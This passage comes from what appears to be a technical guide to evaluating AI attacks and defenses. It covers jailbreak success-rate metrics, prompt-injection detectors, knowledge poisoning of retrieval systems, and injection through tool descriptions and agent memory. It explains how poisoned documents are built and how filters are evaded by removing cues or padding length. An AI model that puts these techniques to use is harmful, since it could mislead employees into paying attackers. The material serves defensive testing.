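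On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the cutoff wouldn't have helped much. The judge JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack, and random guessing gives 0.5.

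These figures describe the judges' accuracy only on responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues labeled only these because most failed attacks end in a plain refusal, and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have wasted the budget. This removed most of the easy cases and kept the harmless responses that one judge had misclassified. The four judges would surely have scored higher on a full set. But an ASR is based on the responses a judge flags, and people found many of those harmless.

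Polling several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some of the harmful behaviors, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

These mistakes matter more when an attacker makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. With one attempt per case, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the ASR. With 1,000 attempts per case, it produces at least one false success in 63% of cases, even if the model never responds harmfully. Some attacks also use a judge's verdicts to guide their search, which may lead them toward responses that the judge mislabels.

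Schwinn and colleagues correct for false successes by multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because people read only flagged responses, so it can remove false successes but can't add real ones that the judge missed. It also treats each case as if it had one flagged response. If a third of flagged responses are harmful and a case has five of them, the chance that at least one is harmful is 87%, provided the errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged responses per case instead of stopping at the first.

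### Any attempt or every attempt

Even with a perfect judge, "attack success rate" can mean either the probability that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds or the probability that all of them do. A defender usually wants to know the first, while someone choosing an attack to reuse wants to know the second. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $\theta$, these probabilities are $1-(1-\theta)^N$ and $\theta^N$, respectively.

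If an attack works half the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. The gap is also large when cases differ in difficulty. In the simulated mixture with an average success probability of 9%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds in 41% of cases, and all ten succeed in 0.02%. Two papers could report these two figures for the same attack on the same system if one counted a case as a success when any attempt succeeded and the other only when every attempt did.

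The "any" figure is ASR@N, which the company needs for its invoices. The "every" figure measures how reliable an attack is. Reliability matters to an attacker who gets only one chance, or to a tester who wants to rerun the same attack after each change to a filter.

Monteuuis and colleagues (May 2026) use an "every" rule, which counts an attack as successful only if every repeated trial succeeds, but their evaluation mainly repeats the judge's verdict rather than the attack. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The ASR of PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. When the judge ran at temperature 0, ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one, so the drop came from randomness in the judge.

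The largest effect was on Crescendo, an attack that works up to a forbidden request over several turns. Under the ten-verdict rule, its ASR was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% with the judge at temperature 1. The results section reports this 54-point difference as a fall in the ASR, but the paper's introduction describes it as *inflation* of the ASR from a single verdict.

The success rate should also fall for an arithmetic reason. If a judge marks a response as harmful 90% of the time, the response gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time, though it may still be harmful. Monteuuis and colleagues think success rates based on a single verdict are biased upward, but they had no human labels to separate false successes from real ones on which the judge's verdict varied. Running the judge at temperature 0 removes the variation with much less computation, though a repeatable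 verdict can still be wrong.

Their rule works better for selecting attacks. Requiring ten successes instead of one before accepting a prompt raised the accepted prompts' later ten-verdict ASR by 12 to 30 points.

### What a defense costs

The errors described so far occur in measuring attacks. A filter makes the same kinds of error in classifying documents, and these harm the people who use the system.

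Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and the company's filter catches 95% of malicious documents and flags 1% of harmless ones. Write $\pi$ for the share of documents that are malicious, $t$ for the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ for the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f} = \frac{0.0001\times 0.95}{0.0001\times 0.95+0.9999\times 0.01} \approx 0.94\%$$

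Out of a million documents, the filter correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 9,999. A reviewer has to read more than 100 flagged documents to find one attack, and will probably stop reading carefully. If the filter were tested on a benchmark where half the documents are malicious, 99% of its flags would be right.

At the original rate of attack, half the flags would be right only if the filter flagged no more than about 1 harmless document in 10,000. Most published rates are far higher. The defense in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flags 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, usually because they contain language that resembles instructions, as technical manuals do. *WARD* (2026) reports that its guard for web-browsing agents raises false alarms on 0.2% to 0.4% of steps. If the company's filter had a false alarm rate of 0.2%, fewer than 5% of its flags would be right.

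The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. If someone were targeting the company and 1 document in 100 were malicious, about half of the original filter's flags would be correct.

One false alarm can also stop a whole task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this by running the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with no attacker and no language model, so every output was harmless. One of the fifteen detectors, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the outputs. Each task needs several outputs, and 69.1% of tasks had at least one flagged, which would have stopped them. The same detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, so a company can't estimate how often a detector will stop harmless tasks by testing it on ordinary prose. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its most suspicious score to a message confirming a password change.

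Some newer detectors did much better. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,872 harmless outputs from two agent benchmarks. By the $3/n$ rule, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.16%. At that rate, if 1 document in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise at least 16 false alarms for every correct one. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless documents without a single flag.

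A detector with a low false-positive rate can still disrupt an agent's work, because correct flags can stop the work too. He et al. put PromptGuard in front of an agent running on Qwen3-4B and attacked the agent with ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates conversation formatting. The table shows the results.

| | No defense | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 46.19% | 0.24% |
| User tasks finished under attack | 31.90% | 16.19% |
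| User tasks finished with no attack | 61.86% | 63.92% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every attack and did not impair the agent in ordinary use. But under attack, the agent finished only 16.19% of user tasks, about half as many as with no defense. He et al. explain that detectors of this kind discard the whole flagged output, including the data that the agent needs. If a supplier's delivery note contains an injected sentence, for example, the detector discards the delivery date too. An outsider who only wants to disrupt a company's work can therefore trigger the filter deliberately. This may not require a real injection, since *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes short inserted texts that made safeguards block harmless requests.

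The loss isn't inevitable. He and colleagues trained a model to ignore injections while still using the surrounding data. Under the same attack, it completed 58.10% of user tasks, and the attack succeeded in 1.43% of cases. However, they developed the model themselves, and the attack was fixed.

### When two rates are comparable

The success rates of two studies can be compared only if both count successes the same way. Both must use the same definition of harm, the same judge with the same instructions, cutoff and temperature, and the same unit of counting, either a single response or a request with many responses. They must also use the same cases and model settings, and give the attacker the same access to the system.

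The number and arrangement of attempts must also match. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests to the model Vicuna, while a method that rewrites the request succeeded on 64%. When DeepInception got five responses per request instead of one, and the rewriting method got one search instead of five separate ones, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting method's fell to 16%. The two still didn't use equal computing power, because rewriting makes extra calls to a model. Studies also need a baseline that sends the unchanged requests the same number of times. If an attack on Llama 2 scores 50% with 100 tries and the baseline also scores 50%, the attack hasn't improved the success rate.

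Figures for usefulness under attack are just as easy to misread, because papers count completed tasks differently. *PromptArmor* counts a user's task as complete only if the agent also avoids the attacker's task, while He and colleagues count it whether or not the attack succeeds. They report that one trained model completed 92.5% of user tasks while the attack succeeded in 30% of cases. Under *PromptArmor*'s definition, that model could score at most 70%.

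A fair comparison of detectors holds the harm from false alarms constant. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) adjusts each detector's cutoff until false alarms reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, then compares attack success rates. Liu sets each cutoff so that the detector flags 1% of harmless texts. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in PIGuard's training data. These included none of the test attacks, but the test attacks came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of text, so the 95.1% mostly reflects familiarity with the benchmark.

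When two studies differ only in the judge, researchers can make the results comparable without rerunning the attacks, provided both studies saved their responses. They can run one judge over both sets and have people check a sample from each, including some responses that the judge marked as harmless.

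## Manipulated retrieval

Most of the attacks described so far work by getting a model to follow an instruction. An outsider can also corrupt the email assistant's answers with a document that contains a false statement but no instructions, which researchers call knowledge poisoning. Suppose an employee asks which bank account to use for a freight supplier's invoices. If someone has put a letter with a different account number into the company's files, the assistant may find the letter and repeat the number, and the employee may then pay a thief. A detector that looks for injected instructions would miss the letter because it contains none.

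### How a document reaches the model

Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder turns every document in the collection into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. (Long documents go in as separate passages.) The encoder's training makes texts on similar subjects produce vectors that point in similar directions. When a question $Q$ arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever gives each document $T_i$ the score

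$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and documents, which may be the same program. Sim measures the similarity of the two vectors they produce, often as the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever picks the $k$ documents with the highest scores, where $k$ is commonly 5 or 10 in experiments. The surrounding code adds these documents to the model's input alongside the question, and the model answers from them.

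The retrieval score depends on what a document is about, not on whether it is true or who wrote it, so a forged letter about a supplier's account can score as high as a genuine one.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that a poisoned document must meet. The retriever must rank it among the top $k$ documents for the question, since otherwise the model never reads it. The document must also lead the model to give the attacker's answer, which Zou and colleagues test by giving the model the poisoned document alone.

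### Five documents among 2.7 million

The two conditions, scoring high enough to be retrieved and conveying the false answer, can conflict. A copy of the question would score high but contain no answer, while a false statement alone may score lower than the genuine documents. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each document from two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ joins two texts. $I$ carries the false answer, and $S$ raises the similarity score without interfering with $I$. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can use them to optimize $S$, and one who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as $S$.

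In the paper's main example, Zou and colleagues added five such documents per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions, although the attacker could not read the collection or query the model or the retriever. The paper dates from February 2024 and covers eight models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so the result does not show how a current model would perform. But researchers still test defenses with this attack, so the way it builds documents still affects their results.

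The size of the collection gave so little protection because the model receives only $k$ documents, however many the collection contains. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) later found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that when the attack used the question as $S$, the top five documents were all poisoned on 86 of 100 questions, so the model received no genuine documents for those questions.

Fetching more documents doesn't necessarily help. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, set $k$ to 50 and again planted five documents per question. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 67% of questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and on 87% from HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two documents. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is old, but at most a tenth of what it read was poisoned. Many of the other documents were probably on the right subject but didn't contain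 the answer, so few would have offered a competing one.

### Attacks with a single document

Several near-identical documents might attract attention, and some outsiders can add only one. *CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), therefore uses a single document per question, which presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. Another attack, AuthChain, supports the false answer with a chain of evidence and references to authorities.

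*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a short narrative. The planted document presents the usual answer as formerly correct, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and names several institutions that supposedly agree on the new one. In the paper's example, the false story is that newly found studio contracts corrected the cast list of the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. Before planting a document, the attacker checks that a separate model gives the false answer after reading it, and has the document rewritten if it doesn't.

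With one document per question, ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. It matched or beat the strongest earlier attack in all twelve combinations of dataset and model, by up to 11 percentage points. But retrieval was unusually easy because the poisoned documents competed with very few genuine passages. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million. They tested no defenses, and by default the model that wrote the poisoned documents also judged the answers. Their results are decent evidence that such a story can mislead small open models once it is retrieved, but much weaker evidence about whether it would be retrieved from a large collection.

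The supplier's bank may really have closed the old account. A genuine notice would have the same form as the forged one, with an old number, a reason and a new number. Neither a model nor an employee can reliably tell them apart by reading them, so someone would have to check where each came from.

Other poisoned documents attack availability by making a system refuse questions it should answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG. An attacker using them doesn't need a believable false account number, because the employee gets no number.

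All these attackers know the question in advance. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 31 describe attackers who instead target questions they can't list beforehand, such as anything about a certain company, or try to extract unknown contents of the collection. Only 2 of the 56 defense papers address such broad targets. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also describes documents that the retriever fetches only when a question contains a particular trigger, so they don't affect ordinary test questions. Some attacks plant similar records in an agent's memory rather than in a shared collection.

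### Filters that recognize the test

The most direct defense is a filter that scores each retrieved document and drops suspicious ones before they reach the model. Many papers report that such filters catch nearly all poisoned documents. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym traced much of this success to how researchers had made those documents.

PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every document it plants. Genuine documents rarely contain the full question, so a filter can catch the poison by searching for the question, without assessing any claim. Kumar and Sahaym measured the share of poisoned documents that contain the question, which they call containment. They also measured length overlap, the share of poisoned documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the genuine ones. Anyone can calculate both measures before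 running a filter.

They then reviewed 21 published evaluations of defenses. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the question. In five others, the poison was recognizable by its length or by repeated text. In two it had neither cue, and for six the published material was not enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defense used.

To test how much the question mattered, Kumar and Sahaym took the original PoisonedRAG documents for Natural Questions and deleted only the question at the start of each. The retriever still fetched 93% of them. The table shows how much poison several defenses missed before and after the deletion, on the same 40 questions. The first row is only a check for the question's text, not a real defense.

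| Detector | Poison missed, question included | Poison missed, question deleted | Genuine documents flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question match only | 0% | 88% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| Improbable text (perplexity) | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |

RAGuard checks how predictable a document's text is and how closely it resembles the question, and its AUC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. RAGDefender and TrustRAG were less affected because they look for groups of similar documents. The perplexity filter missed all the poisoned documents in both cases because a language model had written them in fluent English.

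On the original documents, the question match did better than every published filter in the table. Near-perfect detection of such poison is therefore no evidence that a filter can do more than the question match.

### A good ranking without a usable threshold

Length caused a different failure in a medical collection. The poisoned documents were all shorter than the normal range, so a program that only counted words caught every one without a false alarm. The filter Kumar and Sahaym trained, which used length among many other features, also caught every poisoned document.

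They then padded the poison to normal length with words from genuine medical texts in random order. Their filter's scores still separated poison from genuine documents well, with an AUC of 0.953, but at its own threshold the filter missed 98.6% of the poison. With a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine documents, it would have missed 32.1%.

The filter had learned to give short documents higher scores. Padding the poisoned documents lowered their scores until nearly all fell below the threshold, though most still scored above most genuine documents. Attention Tracker failed in the same way on exam questions. A version of the filter trained without the length feature missed only 2.6% of the padded poisoned documents, which is strong evidence that the original filter failed because it relied on length.

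A company has no labeled examples of an attack it hasn't seen, so it can't use them to choose a filter's threshold. It can instead set the threshold from genuine documents alone by deciding how many false alarms to accept. Kumar and Sahaym tried a version of this on poisoned documents padded with ordinary medical sentences. It reduced the share missed from 98.3% to 75.0% and flagged an additional 1.47% of genuine documents. Even this modest improvement requires a filter that still tends to rank poisoned documents as more suspicious than genuine ones. When they removed both the question and the length difference, the filter's AUC dropped to 0.503, about the same as guessing, so no threshold could help.

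The original benchmark can't show whether a company has chosen its threshold well. An obvious cue pushes the scores of poisoned documents close to 1 and those of genuine ones close to 0, so every threshold in between produces the same decisions. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, three different rules for choosing a threshold treated every document identically, although in five of those 12, two of the rules are the same by definition.

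Removing cues can also make the retriever less likely to fetch the planted documents. In the medical collection without either cue, the filter missed all the poison that reached it, but the retriever fetched only 18% of the planted documents. Kumar and Sahaym count an attack as successful only if the retriever still fetches the document, the false claim is still intact and the filter lets it through. They met these conditions more often with a stronger attack, in which they edited real passages to change only the target fact and matched their length. For Natural Questions, the retriever fetched 86.2% of the planted documents, and the filter missed 94.8% of those it fetched.

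The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection, between 21,000 and 34,000 documents in each, and a single retriever in the main tests. Kumar and Sahaym generated the poison for three of the four collections from published templates and rewrote most of the defenses. Containment and length overlap also predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 comparisons, so they are more useful for identifying an easy benchmark than for predicting how a particular filter will perform. The simplest test gave the most convincing result because it used the original attack's documents and changed only the opening question.

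An attacker can also design documents to lack the cue from the start. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first confirmed that older attacks are easy to catch, as a simple search for text close to the question reduced the success of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt injection to below 12% on every dataset and model. The paper's own attack takes several pieces of relevant, ordinary text, swaps some words to move the pieces' vectors apart, and then joins each piece to text with the false answer. This makes the finished documents less likely to form a conspicuous group.

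On HotpotQA questions, CamoDocs had an average success rate across seven defenses of 61.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, both much newer than the models in the PoisonedRAG paper. This was the highest average of the attacks compared, but one of the seven defenses was the question search, which lowers the average of every older attack. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG did better against some of the other defenses, because a document containing the question ranks higher. CamoDocs also needed ten documents per question, and an outsider may struggle to get ten letters about the same bank account into a company's files.

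### Clustering and agreement

TrustRAG filters the retrieved documents as a set, in two stages. The first groups them by their vectors and removes groups whose vectors are suspiciously close together. The second removes documents that conflict with what the model learned in training about the question. The first stage is well suited to catching PoisonedRAG, because that attack's five documents per question have nearly the same content.

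Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on ten documents per question, five poisoned and five genuine. The first stage removed 99.6% of the poisoned documents when they contained the question and 98.0% when they didn't, along with 12.2% of the genuine documents. But when it received only the five highest-ranked documents, as in the published code, it removed all of them on 84 of 100 questions, including any genuine documents the model could have used. In the medical collection, padding the poisoned documents with shuffled words raised the share that the first stage missed from zero to 82.7%.

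Jung and colleagues found that TrustRAG sharply reduced accuracy even with no attacker. They tested it on NeoQA, a dataset of questions about invented events, which a model can answer only from the documents it reads. TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A company's files are more like NeoQA than like trivia about films and mountains, since no model learned the freight supplier's account number in training. The second stage compares documents with the model's own knowledge, so it can't catch a false account number.

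Genuine documents also agree with each other, as when ten real invoices from the supplier show the same account number and one forged letter shows another. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects TRACE, a detector that raises an alarm when the same words strongly influence the model's answer in several documents. TRACE gave false alarms in 13% of ordinary cases and in 39% of cases where at least three genuine documents supported the right answer. The second figure comes from only 17 questions, each tested on three models, but one would expect an increase because TRACE can't distinguish genuine agreement from planted agreement.

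*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead treats agreement among documents as a sign that they are genuine. The defense feeds each document, along with the question, to a separate model, records how the document changes that model's internal state, and drops documents whose effect differs from the majority's. Quan and colleagues prove that it removes every poisoned document if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned and the poisoned and genuine documents have clearly different effects. They acknowledge that the second assumption won't hold for every false document. A company also has no easy way to check whether that assumption holds for an attack it hasn't seen.

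TRIS, a defense by Munir and colleagues, groups the retrieved documents using a different encoder from the retriever's, keeps the largest group, and then drops documents whose opening resembles the question. These two checks reduced the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it, the rate rose to 32%. An optional third check, in which a language model compares each document with its own knowledge, lowered the rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Munir and colleagues also described two stronger kinds of attacker, who know more about the defense's models and thresholds, but did not test TRIS against either.

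### Voting, and a guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, the only one of these defenses with a proof that covers any text an attacker might write. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer the question once per group, so a malicious passage can affect only the answer from its own group. It then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each.

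Combining the groups' answers takes care because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One method extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final reply from only the frequent ones. The other combines the groups' probabilities for each next token. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no single group can dominate the total.

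As a simplified example of how the guarantee works, suppose the retriever fetches eight passages about the supplier's account and the model answers from each one separately. Seven answers give the right number, and one gives an outdated number from an old letter. The system picks the most common answer.

Now an attacker plants $k'$ passages that reach the top eight. They push out $k'$ genuine passages, because the retriever still fetches only eight. In the worst case, all of those had voted for the right number, and every planted passage votes for its rival. The right answer then has $7-k'$ votes and the rival has $1+k'$. With two planted passages, the right answer wins by 5 votes to 3, whatever the attacker wrote. With three, the vote is 4 to 4, and the attacker may win. If the right answer starts with $v_1$ votes and its closest rival with $v_2$, it is safe as long as

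$$v_1-k' > v_2+k' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k' < \frac{v_1-v_2}{2}$$

For a vote of 7 to 1, the number of planted passages must be below 3, so the guarantee covers up to two. The calculation allows for every possible text, so testers don't have to guess what the attacker will write.

Xiang and colleagues state the general property in terms of a quality score $M$, which for a factual question is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $a$ be the correct answer and $\mathcal{R}'$ the set of all answers the system could give after an attacker adds $k'$ passages of any content at any rank. The system has $\tau$-robustness on that question if

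$$M(r',a)\ge\tau \quad\text{for every } r'\in\mathcal{R}'$$

This security claim covers every input within the attacker's budget, like the one for the email assistant, but only for one question at a time. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack and had a guarantee for 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly, with no guarantees. Most of the tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. The questions without a guarantee weren't necessarily vulnerable. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%.

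The guarantee depends on $k'$, which the attacker may be able to choose. If he plants six passages about the supplier's account, the vote in the example becomes 1 to 7 in the worst case, and the system returns his number. Jung and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice when they planted ten documents per question. More than half of the retrieved set was often malicious, and RobustRAG offered little protection from either CamoDocs or PoisonedRAG.

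Even a minority of malicious passages can determine the system's answer if most of the genuine ones don't contain the correct one. Xiang and colleagues note that useful passages have to outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person reading the passages couldn't work out the truth. For example, if only one genuine letter contains the account number, a single forged letter with a different number produces a tie.

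A company can make the assumption more realistic by limiting who may add documents and how many passages can be retrieved from one source. An attacker with several identities could get around the second limit, so the company also has to control who counts as a source. Xu and colleagues count 42 attack papers that begin by adding malicious content to the collection, but only 4 defense papers that act mainly at that stage, for example by recording where documents came from.

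Voting also works badly when an answer requires two documents. If one file gives the supplier's name and another gives its account number, a model that is given only one of them can't answer. In a test by Munir and colleagues on HotpotQA, majority voting reduced the attack success rate to 1% but left only 5% of answers correct. They used a simplified copy of RobustRAG at its strictest setting, so the original may perform better.

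### Harmful answers without an attacker

Documents can make answers less safe even if nobody wrote them to do so. Xiang and colleagues mention that Google's AI search summaries suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on the web. A reader who opens the original page can often tell that a tip is a joke or badly out of date, but a passage taken from the page may lack the heading or date that made this clear.

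Defenses against poisoning may not help here. If several pages repeat the same bad advice, a vote will favor it, and a filter for unusual pages may not catch any of them.

Retrieval may also affect which requests a model refuses, so a company shouldn't rely only on refusal tests run without it. A tester can send the same forbidden requests without documents, with harmless documents on other subjects, and with harmless documents on the subject of the request. If refusals drop even with unrelated documents, the longer input or its format is the likely cause. If they drop only with related ones, the tester should look at what the documents contain. She should also check whether the harmful parts of an answer come from the documents or from the model, because removing documents will fix only the first.

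### Testing a document collection

The tester should work on a copy of the document collection so that no employee receives a planted answer. She begins by listing everyone who can get text into the original, including suppliers who send letters, customers who fill in forms and employees with access to shared folders. The threat model includes how many documents each of them could add.

Next the evaluator picks questions where a wrong answer would do damage, such as those about payments, contracts and access rights. She includes some whose answers appear in many documents and some whose answers appear in only one. She writes each question in several ways, because an attacker has to guess how an employee will phrase it, and an attack that works only on the guessed wording is less dangerous. For each question she chooses a specific false answer and checks that the system doesn't already give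 it when run on the clean collection.

The planted documents should vary in number and form. The tester can use one document per question to represent an outsider with a single chance, five to allow comparison with published results, and a larger number to see what happens when planted documents fill most of the retrieved set. Only some should contain the question, and all should match genuine files in length. A few should look like ordinary corrections, and others should be written to block an answer rather than change it. The tester also needs untargeted questions on the same subject to see whether the planted documents affect those too.

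For each run she records whether the retriever fetched a planted document, at what rank, whether the filter let it through, and what the system answered. The attack success rate is then a product:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr(\text{reaches the model}) \times \Pr(\text{false answer} \mid \text{reaches the model})$$

An attack success rate of 18% could mean that the model resists most of the planted documents it receives, or that it accepts all of them but the retriever rarely fetches any. In the second case, a small change to the retriever could make the system much less secure. Testers can measure how often the model accepts planted documents by placing one at the top of its input, as Munir and colleagues did in one of their tests.

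She then changes one setting at a time. A larger $k$ may bring in more genuine documents, but it also lets in planted documents that ranked too low before. Moving a planted document from first to last among the retrieved documents shows how much the model's answer depends on order. A different retriever may rank the same document much higher or lower. She should test on the full collection, because a planted document has too little competition in a sample of a few hundred files.

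The tester should also run every defense on unpoisoned files like the company's own. This test should include questions on which many genuine documents agree, real corrections such as a supplier's change of account, and facts the model can't know from training. TrustRAG and TRACE made many of their mistakes on this kind of material. The tester should report how many genuine documents the defense removed and how many questions the system could no longer answer.

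The company should repeat the test whenever it connects a new source or changes the encoder, the retriever, $k$, the filter, the model or the way it splits documents into passages. It should also repeat the test at intervals, because the collection changes even when nobody changes the settings. If the retriever fetches five documents, a forged letter that ranks sixth doesn't reach the model, but it will as soon as someone deletes an old invoice that ranked above it.

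## Tool results, memory and conversation history

A forged letter can change the email assistant's answer even when the employee asks the same question. The context is everything the model reads besides the current request. It includes retrieved documents such as this letter, the results of other tools, notes from past sessions and earlier turns of the conversation, and an attacker can influence all of these.

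"Pay the invoice that came this morning" is a safe request if the only invoice came from a supplier, but unsafe if a stranger also sent one. A single-turn test with a clean context covers only one of the contexts in which the assistant may receive that request. A tester could try many requests this way and still know very little about how the assistant behaves in the contexts an attacker can create.

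The delay before harm appears also matters. Chu classifies attacks by whether they cause harm within one model call, within one session, or only in a later session. A further class covers harm that comes from the model's own weights or has no single trigger. The survey, which includes work up to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions.

### Tool results and tool descriptions

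An agent reads the result of one tool before it chooses the next, so an attacker who controls one result can influence every later step. Suppose an employee's assistant opens a hostile email, searches the invoice folder and then sends a message. The employee has authorized each kind of action, and the harm comes only from the combination. A tester who sends the request to the model alone and reads the reply won't see this, because no tool has returned anything yet.

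Tool descriptions can also carry attacks. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a tool's provider also supplies the text that explains it to the model. Chu warns that a malicious provider can hide instructions in this text to steal data, and that the agent can't tell such a provider from a legitimate one. Because the description is in the input from the start of the session, it can affect unrelated requests even if the agent never calls the tool. A tester who plants attacks only in emails and files would miss these attacks. Reading the descriptions once before launch isn't enough, because the provider can change them afterwards.

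The largest recent experiment on indirect injection was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and left the user with no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

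Concealment matters because an employee who reads "I have forwarded the invoices to the auditor" can raise the alarm. Requiring it also means that these rates exclude successful attacks that the user could have noticed. If participants divided their attempts evenly, each model faced about 21,000, so even the most resistant model's 0.5% rate represents roughly 100 successful attacks.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helped design the competition, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, calls this kind of attack agent hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the competition's paper, reports that the researchers gave both government bodies the full set of attacks and each developer the attacks on its own models.

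An earlier competition, held with UK AISI in March and April 2025, was larger and wasn't limited to indirect attacks. Participants tried to cause 44 specific harmful behaviors for a share of $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) count 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Over 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%, almost the same share as in the later competition. The similar rates don't show that models failed to improve, because the scenarios, participants and definition of success had all changed.

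### Memory kept between sessions

If the assistant keeps notes, an outsider's attack can take effect weeks after it is made. Suppose a stranger writes in an email that the company's auditor should get a copy of every invoice, and gives an address. The assistant forwards nothing, but it saves the remark as a preference. Weeks later, an employee asks it to send an invoice, and the surrounding code adds the saved remark to the input because it seems relevant. The remark no longer appears inside a stranger's email, so the model may treat it as something the company wants.

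A test that ends with the first session would count the attack as failed, because the assistant read a hostile email and did nothing wrong. A test that runs only the later request, with an empty memory, would also miss the attack. Narisetty and colleagues therefore have good reason to count stored memory as untrusted input, along with tool results, even though the agent wrote it.

An attacker may be able to plant records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, without sending a document. Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that does this with an injection success rate of 98.2%. This is most worrying when several people share one memory, because the agent may consult one user's record while working for another.

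The 98.2% measures planting, though, and two more things have to happen before anyone suffers harm:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{stored}) \times \Pr(\text{fetched} \mid \text{stored}) \times \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{fetched})$$

If an agent fetched a record that an attacker had planted in its memory in 10% of later sessions, and acted on it in half of those, the probability of harm in any one session would be about 5%. But the record stays until somebody deletes it, so the attacker gets another chance in each new session without any further work.

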